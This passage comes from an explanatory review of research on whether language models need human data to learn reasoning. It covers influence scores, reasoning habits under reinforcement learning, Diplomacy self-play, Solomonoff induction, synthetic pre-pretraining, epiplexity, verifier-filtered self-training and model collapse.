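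The influential documents often contained a method for solving the problem. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, supplied ten times as many of the top documents as expected from its share of the data.

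The 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models could have relied on rarer documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums. A more important limit is that documents that influenced one type of problem mostly did not influence the others in the same way. The models seem to have learned several separate procedures, and the study provides little evidence of a general ability to reason.

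There is also some doubt about how reliable influence scores are. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check whether the scores identified the sentences responsible for what a model had learned. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. This makes the correlations across millions of documents more trustworthy than any single document's rank. The test did not cover reasoning.

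Other work supports the idea that models need training examples of facts in use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, built an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, where applying a relation to one entity leads to another. They trained a small transformer on every fact by itself, but included only some of the facts in worked chains of several steps. They then tested it on chains that included the remaining facts. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone.

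A program generated all the data in that experiment, so models may need worked procedures but not people to write them. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that data generated by simple algorithms can improve particular reasoning skills.

### Habits that help a model learn

Some base models gain much more than others from the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. The player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the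 problems and Llama 30%.

The researchers traced the gap to four habits in the models' written working: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and reasoning backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often before reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of example solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. Llama then matched Qwen after reinforcement learning.

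Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Examples with empty working or meaningless filler left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone could not explain the gain.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to get the same effect from web text. They used a model to select mathematical pages that showed the habits and rewrite them as questions with working and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material, Llama again caught up with Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text without the habits brought little improvement.

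This is good evidence that the data a model is trained on before reinforcement learning affects how much it gains from that stage, though the evidence comes from one game and small models. It also suggests that the crucial data can be a tiny addition to ordinary pretraining, and that another model can generate it.

Human text is not an especially rich source of these habits. The researchers found backtracking and checking to be infrequent in two large collections of mathematical web pages, perhaps because people usually publish a finished solution and leave out the dead ends. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) treated reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. They proved that a model that imitates only the shortest correct paths fails to learn efficient backtracking, whereas reinforcement learning can teach it by rewarding the outcome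 alone. Their proof, however, concerns models that have already been pretrained.

In practice the base model still matters. *Vero* (2026), which studies reasoning about images, reports that after reinforcement learning a Qwen2.5 model had a backtracking rate of about 0.01, compared with 0.12 to 0.48 for a newer Qwen3 model. A Qwen2.5 model had backtracked readily in Countdown, so the habit may not carry over from one kind of task to another. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also treats backtracking and checking as behaviours that base models already have, but notes that researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

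### Conventions that self-play misses

A game with several players may have many good ways to play, and these may be incompatible with each other, whereas a mathematics problem has the same answer whoever solves it. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, so allies have to anticipate each other's orders.

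In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, by self-play from random parameters. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. Earlier programs for games with so many options had relied on human games or on detailed, expert-designed rewards. DORA instead looked for better actions by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units in actions it already favoured. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. This weakens the exploration argument, because DORA used a better search method in place of human data.

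Self-play can succeed in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because suitable methods approach a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average to any opponent. That guarantee does not hold when players need allies. Suppose two allies can break through in the north or the south, but only if both attack in the same place. Either choice is stable once both have made it, because neither ally gains by switching alone. A program that has only ever had partners who attack in the north will fail with partners who attack in the south, however well it plans.

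The seven-player results fit this explanation. The researchers placed one program among six copies of another, so an equally good player would score about 14.3%.

| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
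| A self-play program with human-like candidate moves | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs are the best evidence that conventions are the cause. They used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. If one had been stronger, it should have done well there.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the self-play but tied it to human play. In training their program, Diplodocus, they had each player maximise

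u − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score, π is the player's strategy, and τ is a strategy that imitates people. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As the search settles, the probability of each action approaches a value proportional to τ · exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's estimated value.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the search estimates their values at 0.20 and 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses A about 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. If the two actions are equally valuable, the program keeps the human proportions whatever the value of λ. The penalty selects the human convention when several would work equally well, while allowing the program to correct human mistakes. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of values for λ and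 uses a very small λ for its own moves.

The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The programs' standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the result does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

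Starting from human games was not enough in Diplomacy either. In matches among programs, a version of DORA that first imitated people and then trained freely scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA itself and 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Without a penalty for departing from human play, the program drifted away from it as training continued.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that attempts to build cooperative programs without human data have had some success in simplified settings but have not competed with people in large ones. A program could also learn human conventions by playing with people, but it would have to learn from far fewer games than self-play provides. This approach would fit Silver and Sutton's view that people are part of a program's experience.

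The argument from convention applies only where a machine has to work with people. DORA played well among copies of itself, so its failure with unfamiliar players was not a failure to reason. A theorem prover doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, because Lean accepts any valid proof, however strange it looks to a mathematician.

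## The case that computation can supply reasoning and human data only facts

The third position on human data generalizes the contrast between Diplomacy and theorem proving. On this view, natural data mixes contingent information, which has to come from the world, with universal structure, which a machine can generate by computation. Contingent information includes the capital of France, the spelling of English words, the habits of Diplomacy players and what people value. Universal structure includes patterns common to essays, songs and computer programs, which all repeat earlier passages and nest smaller parts inside larger ones.

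On this view, human text helps a model learn to reason mainly as a convenient source of patterns that the model could have found elsewhere. In practice, these patterns are harder to separate from facts about human conventions. A machine could in principle derive the formula for the slope of a line from definitions, but people chose the definitions, the notation and the problems worth solving with them. A machine that knew only universal structure also could not read a question in English.

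### Solomonoff induction

The theory behind this position goes back to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict any sequence that a computer could produce. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains the idea with a monkey at a typewriter. A monkey typing at random will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey typing random programs into a computer will produce them sooner, because language is regular enough that a program that prints the works is shorter than the works themselves.

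Suppose the target is a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Random typing produces it with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000. If a 100-bit program prints it, random programming produces it with a probability of at least 1 in 2^100. Adding up all the programs that print a sequence y gives its probability under the universal distribution:

m(y) = Σ 2^(−|x|)

The sum runs over the programs x that print y, and |x| is the length of x in bits. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. Short programs contribute most to the sum, so the method favours simple explanations.

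If a 1,000-bit program describes the process that generates the data, Solomonoff induction's total prediction loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the process in advance, however long the data runs. Those 1,000 bits are roughly the contingent information, because they specify which of the possible processes generated the data.

Bloem argues that the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule this out. The theorem implies that all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible task, but that average includes data with no pattern at all. Sequences that a computational process produces from random input all share some patterns, and they probably include any data worth analysing by computer.

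No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to know the output of every program, including programs that never stop. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Sterkenburg, who found that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. Experiments therefore have to show how well practical versions work. For *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), researchers trained neural networks on the outputs of programs for universal Turing machines, which are simple computers that can in principle run any computation.

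### How a generator learns which programs to write

Few random programs print anything useful to learn from, so in the experiment by Cowsik and colleagues, the network that writes programs (the generator) has to find ones that help a second network (the learner). The learner predicts each byte (a number from 0 to 255) of a program's output from the bytes before it. The programming language has instructions that move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a loop, and read or print a byte. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, so it outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

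With this arrangement, the learner doesn't need a first success before it can start learning. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and its memory wraps around at the ends. The learner also gets a training signal from every byte, instead of only from rare correct answers.

In each round, the generator writes new programs, the machine runs them, and the learner takes one training step on their outputs. The pool of programs also includes some from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones. The generator then takes a step of reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from random programming, in which each extra instruction makes a program less likely, much as in Solomonoff's formula.

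A reward for difficulty fails on random bytes because no model can predict them better than by guessing, which gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. They therefore stay as hard at the end of training as at the start. A program can also produce them easily by copying random input to its output.

Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from it would continue the learner's recent progress:

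r = |g · (P ⊙ Δ)|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output. Δ is the learner's parameters from halfway through its training so far, minus its current parameters. P rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose a learner had only two parameters and the rescaled Δ was (3, 0). A program with gradient (2, 0) would earn a reward of 6. A program the learner had already mastered would have a gradient near (0, 0) and earn almost nothing. Random bytes might produce a large gradient, such as (0, 5), but would earn nothing. Each random sequence pushes the parameters in a different direction, so over many rounds the pushes tend to cancel out and add little to Δ.

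The researchers tested this reward by changing one part at a time, using models with 1 million parameters. The table shows the learner's loss on natural data in bits per byte. Lower is better, and a model that gives all 256 possible bytes equal probability scores 8.

| Reward | Web text | Images | Speech (8-bit) | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Without the absolute value | 5.06 | 6.14 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
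| Shuffled at random among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 | 2.50 |
| Based on the learner's last step only | 6.39 | 7.22 | 3.39 | 3.22 |
| No generator, only random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 | 3.02 |
| Reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 7.67 | 8.37 |

Reversing the reward made results much worse, so the formula does separate useful programs from useless ones. But shuffled rewards, which carry no information about individual programs, still did much better than random programming. They kept about three quarters of the generator's benefit on text and over a third on images. Some of the benefit must therefore come from other parts of the procedure, perhaps the altered and repeated programs.

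### Prediction without natural data

Cowsik and colleagues tested larger learners on text, images, speech, music, DNA, source code and formal mathematics, all converted to bytes. Only web text and DNA had influenced training at all, through the choice of settings. For each amount of computation C, the researchers took the lowest loss that any combination of model size, training length and number of averaged models had achieved. They then fitted the curve

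L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

where E is the floor that the loss approaches and b is the rate of improvement. They compared b with published values for models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | b for self-play | b for direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
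| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

At b = 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. The published values for text correspond to 10–20%. Self-play has a higher floor than direct training because the learner never sees the facts, so its steeper curve does not mean that it predicts text better. The published values also come from studies with different models and data.

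Self-play improved much faster as computation increased than a version that drew programs at random from the same language. The choice of programs therefore mattered, not just the ability to run any computation. The researchers also trained models on strings from randomly generated grammars, which have the nested structure of language built in. These models did better on text and code, while self-play did better on images, music and speech. So in this experiment, a person who knew that the target was language could still design better training data than the generator produced.

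The learner also picked up some tasks from examples in its input, without further training. Given enough examples, it reversed strings, tracked a stack of items and looked up values in a list almost perfectly. It also got better at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and at adding two numbers. When adding, it needed about four examples before it began to get the last four binary digits right, and about eight for the first four. Models trained on random programs learned little from examples in this way, and those trained on grammars did well only at looking up values.

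Some of the generator's programs print familiar sequences. For example, `+[.L>]` prints a cell, puts three times its value in the next cell and repeats from that cell, which gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81. By round 512 the researchers had found arithmetic, geometric, quadratic, cubic and Fibonacci sequences. Among 164 million random programs, enough for about 160,000 rounds, they found only arithmetic sequences. They have not yet tested whether these sequences are what helps the learner predict natural data.

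New learners predicted text, audio and images better after training on the generator's later programs than on its earlier ones. The later programs also had higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract.

A learner could improve on many kinds of data just by counting which bytes tend to follow which. Bloem had checked for this in an earlier experiment, which passed random characters through a series of neural networks with random parameters. In theory, each pass can bring the data closer to the universal distribution. Bloem then compared a transformer trained on the results with a Markov model, which predicts each character by counting what has followed the last few characters in the same passage.

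The transformer clearly beat the Markov model on Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of code, and it improved with size, so it had learned more than counting. But it did worse than the Markov model on most of the simple artificial tests, and did not fully learn one in which six random bits were followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem concedes that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

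### A formula for two kinds of data

Researchers often describe a language model's loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the effective amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u is the effective amount of universal structure. C is a constant in this formula, not computation. Increasing D_c or D_u alone reduces the loss only up to a point, because the other term remains.

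Self-play leaves D_c fixed. If D_u grows in proportion to T^η, where T is the amount of self-play, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(γη). That would explain why the loss follows a power law. Suppose missing facts add 0.8 bits per byte to a model's loss and missing structure adds 0.4. With γη = 0.12, ten times as much self-play would reduce the 0.4 to about 0.30 and leave the 0.8 unchanged.

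Natural data increases both quantities. If D_c grows as D^ν and D_u as D^μ, the two terms shrink at rates βν and γμ, and the slower one eventually determines how fast the total loss falls. Self-play can improve only through universal structure, yet it improves at rates similar to direct training. Cowsik and colleagues therefore suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

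The similar rates are weak evidence for this. The researchers did not measure D_c or D_u, and an ordinary power law with a floor fits their curves equally well. Structure could also accumulate at quite different rates in self-play and in natural data, in which case the similarity would be a coincidence. D_c also cannot be exactly zero, because the third term would then be infinite. The learner presumably gets some contingent information from the passage it is reading, such as which bytes a file uses.

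### How much natural data computation can replace

A more practical test is to train a model on synthetic data first and then measure how much natural data it still needs. When Cowsik and colleagues did this with a 24.4-million-parameter model, training settled after 421 million tokens of images, compared with 588 million for a model trained from scratch, and after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million. By the end, however, the first model's advantage in loss had narrowed considerably. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for self-play, which the researchers would spread over many later models.

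Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried simpler synthetic data with larger language models. Before training on text, the models had a short warm-up, known as pre-pretraining, on strings of brackets. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in ([)]. After about 30 million tokens of brackets, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to match a model trained only on text. Random strings made the model worse, and so did too long a warm-up on brackets. Strings that copied the brackets' short-range statistics without obeying the rule helped less than strings that obeyed it.

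In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) warmed up language models on grids of cells that change step by step. A small neural network with random parameters determines each cell's next state from the states of the cells around it. Each sequence uses a different network, so the language model has to work out the rule from the earlier steps. With a warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data, models with up to 3 billion parameters typically ended with 4–6% lower perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token. They also reached the final perplexity of models without the warm-up 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The grid data worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

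Models gained most from automata that produced fairly regular patterns if they went on to train on code, and from those that produced complex patterns if they went on to web text. So the researchers still needed to know something about the natural data to choose the best synthetic data.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports still larger savings from data generated by simple algorithms. When this data made up only 0.1–0.3% of the total, models reached the same loss using 55% of the original text, 67% of the code or 86% of the informal mathematics.

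In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) dispute the value of these savings. They reproduced one of the automaton experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then used smaller random starting values in the layer that represents tokens, which improved the ordinary model by 9.0% and eliminated the automaton's advantage. Lee and colleagues had compared their method with one other way of setting the starting parameters, which did not close the gap.

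Stern and colleagues also asked whether synthetic data is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Models trained partly on brackets and automata never predicted text better than models that spent all their computation on text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the models had to train on them repeatedly. When the warm-up was added to the usual training, it helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text. With the best starting parameters, the benefit disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

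Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found a more lasting benefit. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and averaged their scores on ten language benchmarks. At 3 billion parameters, a model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while an ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up took about 1% of the computation. The benefit persisted at 100 billion tokens but was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, averaging 0.6 points compared with 1.3.

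Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups measured, since benchmark scores can rise even when a model gets no better at predicting text. But Stern and colleagues found no benchmark gain either when they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried only one way of setting the starting parameters, and a better one might have reduced their gains.

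Generated structure should help most when text is scarce, because text supplies universal structure as well as facts. Once a model has enough text, a lack of facts may limit it more than a lack of structure, and generating more structure would then do little for it. Self-play might still help if it found structure that text lacks, but brackets and simple automata are a poor test of that.

### Which skills carry over

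The main ability these models carry over to text seems to be finding relevant information earlier in a sequence, which is the job of a transformer's attention layers. When Lee and colleagues reset different parts of a model after training on automata, resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention components that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training on text, the model worked much better with only those components than with only a random half.

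Stern and colleagues found that models quickly lose their ability to predict synthetic data once training on text begins. Something useful may still survive, since a model could lose the ability to predict brackets, for example, and still use the same components for text. Mixing synthetic data into the text throughout training preserved the ability but did not significantly improve how well the models predicted text.

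Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a warm-up on brackets teaches a model grammar, as Hu and colleagues had suggested. The warm-up improved recall of a list from earlier in a passage in all 12 combinations of model size and training data, but produced a steady gain in judging grammar in only one. A warm-up on automata helped about as much, even though automata have no nested grammar. Both tasks require a model to find a particular earlier position. An exercise in removing duplicates, which only requires remembering which symbols have appeared, lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points.

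A pattern can be universal without being useful to train on. Copying is a standard example of universal structure, but Hu and colleagues found that warm-up training on strings made of a sequence and its exact copy did not improve a model's prediction of text.

Finding earlier information is only part of reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested reasoning more directly with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Starting with automata raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, the share solved within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but there was no significant gain on a programming test. These models had also trained on large amounts of natural text, and the researchers fine-tuned them on examples from GSM8K and the broader set before testing them on each.

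The models that learned entirely from computation are much further from mathematical reasoning. Cowsik and colleagues' small models could process only 4,096 bytes at a time. In the test on formal mathematics, they predicted the next byte of proofs written by people, and did not have to construct or check any proofs.

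## Whether a model can learn anything new from data it made itself

Self-play games, bracket strings and cellular automata provide training data without new observations of the world. AlphaZero beat the best chess programs after training only on its own games, even though a basic theorem of information theory seems to imply that a model can learn nothing new from such data. However, language models that train repeatedly on their own text tend to get worse.

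### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose W is the result of a coin toss and X is a witness's report of it, which is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If a second person retells the report, and also gets it right 90% of the time, the retelling Y carries only 0.32 bits. The data processing inequality generalizes this example. Whenever Y depends on W only through X,

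I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

No amount of work on the report can make it reveal more about the toss.

Let W be the world, X the human text that a model trained on, and Y the text the model writes. The model's parameters depend only on X and on random numbers unrelated to W. Y therefore contains no more information about W than X does, and a second model trained on Y cannot gain more than X contains.

A similar rule applies to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. Running a program on data can raise the data's complexity by at most roughly the program's length.

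Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these rules have an odd implication, which is that AlphaZero learned almost nothing on either measure. Its trained network has tens of millions of parameters and plays chess better than any person. But the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is a short program. The rules of chess also already determine the best move in every position, and a short program could find it by examining every possible continuation.

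### What computation can add

Finzi and colleagues reply that both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer, given the product of two large primes, would know the primes at once. A real computer could not find them in a reasonable time, so it would gain information if given them. In the same way, AlphaZero used thousands of hours of computation to extract knowledge of chess that a player with limited computing power could not have got directly from the rules.

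To measure this kind of knowledge, they ask for the shortest description of some data X that a learner with limited computation could use. Let P be a program that assigns probabilities to the possible data within a time limit T, and let |P| be its length in bits. The best program, P\*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For P\*, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the learner can extract, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner.

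Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches 128 random bits into a million. By Shannon's measure, the output still contains 128 bits of information. But no practical algorithm can distinguish a good generator's output from true randomness, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. A learner with limited compute can find no pattern in the output, so its epiplexity is tiny and a model can't use the information that the computation created.

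Nobody can search through all programs for P\*, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final value. This is the network's loss on each item when it first saw it, minus the finished network's loss on that item, summed over all the training data. The invented losses below, in bits per byte, illustrate this for five successive blocks of 1,000 bytes.

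| Data | Loss in each block | Area above the final loss | Final loss × 5,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant stream | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 bits | 0 bits |
| Pseudorandom bytes | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 bits | 40,000 bits |
| A cellular automaton with complex patterns | 7, 5, 4, 3.5, 3 | 7,500 bits | 15,000 bits |

The network learns the constant stream almost immediately, never makes progress on the pseudorandom bytes, and keeps learning only from the automaton. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous estimate, in which a second network learns from samples the first one produces. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a smaller figure, but the two methods often rank datasets similarly.

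They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and its next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A language model was given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The programs that generated the data differed only in a table of eight entries. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the model learned quickly. Rule 30 produces output that looks random, and the model made no progress. Rule 54 mixes order and disorder, and the loss kept falling as training continued. The same amount of computation therefore produced high epiplexity only under Rule 54.

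### Learning more than the source contains

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid between zero and five cells of the starting row from the model. With five cells hidden, 32 starting rows are possible, so no model can predict the final row with an average loss below 5 bits. The model reached this minimum, and the corresponding minimum for smaller numbers of hidden cells. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, and the computation the model needed grew exponentially, as it would if the model was ruling out the possible starting rows one by one.

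The program that generated the data never had to infer a hidden cell, because it started with the whole row. The model therefore learned a procedure that its source did not use. Similarly, in human text, a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, but a reader predicting the name has to reason from the clues. This weakens the argument that a model trained to imitate people can learn only what they do, although training still does not reward it for writing a better novel than the novelist's.

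Finzi and colleagues emphasize that high epiplexity does not guarantee that data will be useful for a given task. They trained some models on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the position first. Predicting the moves from the final position was harder, and the position-first data had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each task, the models trained on position-first data were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

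In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained one model on each of five kinds of text. They found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven other tests, but with only five data points, this is suggestive at best.

They then used epiplexity to guide a model that writes its own training data. Two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, acted as generator and learner. The generator earned a reward when a batch of its text reduced the learner's loss on everything the generator had written so far. No verifier checked the text. The researchers then fine-tuned the learner on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where it averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2.

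But text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, so the epiplexity reward contributed little. Most of the improvement also came from one grammar test, on which the original model's score varied widely between runs. The learner became worse at predicting real web text, with its perplexity rising from 24.7 to 27.4. The method brought no improvement when both networks started with random parameters.

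Cowsik and colleagues did get useful data from randomly initialised networks, but their generator produced programs, and running them supplied structure that neither network contained. Su and colleagues' generator produced text directly, so its only source of structure was what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

### Training on verified solutions

A verifier can provide information that a model's own samples lack. Filtered self-training uses one in a simple loop:

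1. The model writes one or more solutions to each problem in a collection.
2. A verifier checks the solutions and discards those that fail.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the solutions that pass.
4. The improved model writes new solutions, and the loop begins again.

Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential version in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with a large set of questions that had answers but no working. They put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to write out its reasoning, and kept its working whenever it led to the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for working that would reach it. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of the field, the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

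The method needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem, because a model can guess correctly half the time, and the filter then keeps poor reasoning along with good.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a simpler version, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. In each round they fine-tuned the original base model, which preserved its performance on other tasks better than continuing from the previous round's model. They left out STaR's hints after finding that the hints led to many more solutions with faulty reasoning but a correct answer.

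The filter can be written as a change in the model's probabilities. If π(y | x) is the probability of solution y to problem x, and r is 1 for a solution that passes and 0 for one that fails, then the solutions that remain have probabilities

q(y | x) = r(x, y) · π(y | x) / p

where p is the model's chance of writing a solution that passes. Fine-tuning moves π towards q.

Suppose only 1 sample in 64 passes the verifier. Filtering then multiplies the probability of each passing solution by 64, which corresponds to log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. Those bits come from the verifier, and the model supplies the rest of the solution. If half the samples pass, the verifier contributes 1 bit, and if they all pass, it contributes none. MATH, the collection of competition problems that Singh and colleagues used, has 7,500 training problems. If each required a 1-in-64 selection, a set of one solution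 per problem would contain 45,000 bits from the verifier, which is less than 6 kilobytes.

This small amount of information still raised accuracy on MATH test problems, by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for a larger one. Repeating the loop also helped the larger model, which reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. In programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, a second round made the test results worse. The researchers suspected that the model had begun to fit the training problems too closely.

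The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones in an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once, and fine-tuned it on either one human solution or one of its own for each question. They suggest that its own solutions worked better because they were closer to the way it already wrote. People had still written the problems, the answers and the text on which the model first trained.

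### What the verifier contributes

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) uses the data processing inequality to explain why verification matters. If D is the model's existing data and X is what it needs to learn, a training loop is "information-open" when an outside signal S satisfies

I(X; S | D) > 0

This means the signal contains information about X that D does not. Verifiers, experiments and fixed judges can provide such a signal. A loop that relies only on the model's own output is closed, so it can only preserve or lose information about the task.

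Strictly, this criterion has the same problem with proof checkers that Shannon's theory has with AlphaZero. The rules of logic already determine whether a proof is valid, so an observer with unlimited computation would learn nothing from the checker. A model that cannot reliably check its own proofs does learn from it, for the reason Finzi and colleagues give. A laboratory result, by contrast, can reveal a fact that no amount of computation would have produced. Filtered self-training can therefore teach a model mathematics without new data about the world, but somebody has to supply facts such as the capital of France.

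A verifier's mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 1% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's solutions are correct, about 99% of those that pass will be correct. If only 1 in 64 is correct, the figure falls to 61%, and the model trains on the incorrect ones as if they were correct.

Later methods try to improve the same loop. V-STaR also uses the incorrect solutions, by training a second model to tell good solutions from bad. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that V-STaR gained 4–17% in accuracy on common tests of mathematics and programming. *AdaSTaR* (2025) chooses adaptively which problems to train on. Keeping only correct answers often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right, a side effect that *EpiCaR* (2026) addresses.

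### Model collapse

Errors can build up when models train on unfiltered output from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues named this effect model collapse in 2023, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* drew wide attention to it. Rare things are especially likely to be lost. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a text, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only counted the words in that sample would never produce the missing word, so no later model could learn it from that model's output.

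Whether collapse happens depends on whether developers keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that error keeps growing if developers replace the old data with new data in every generation, but stays within a limit if they add the new data to the old.

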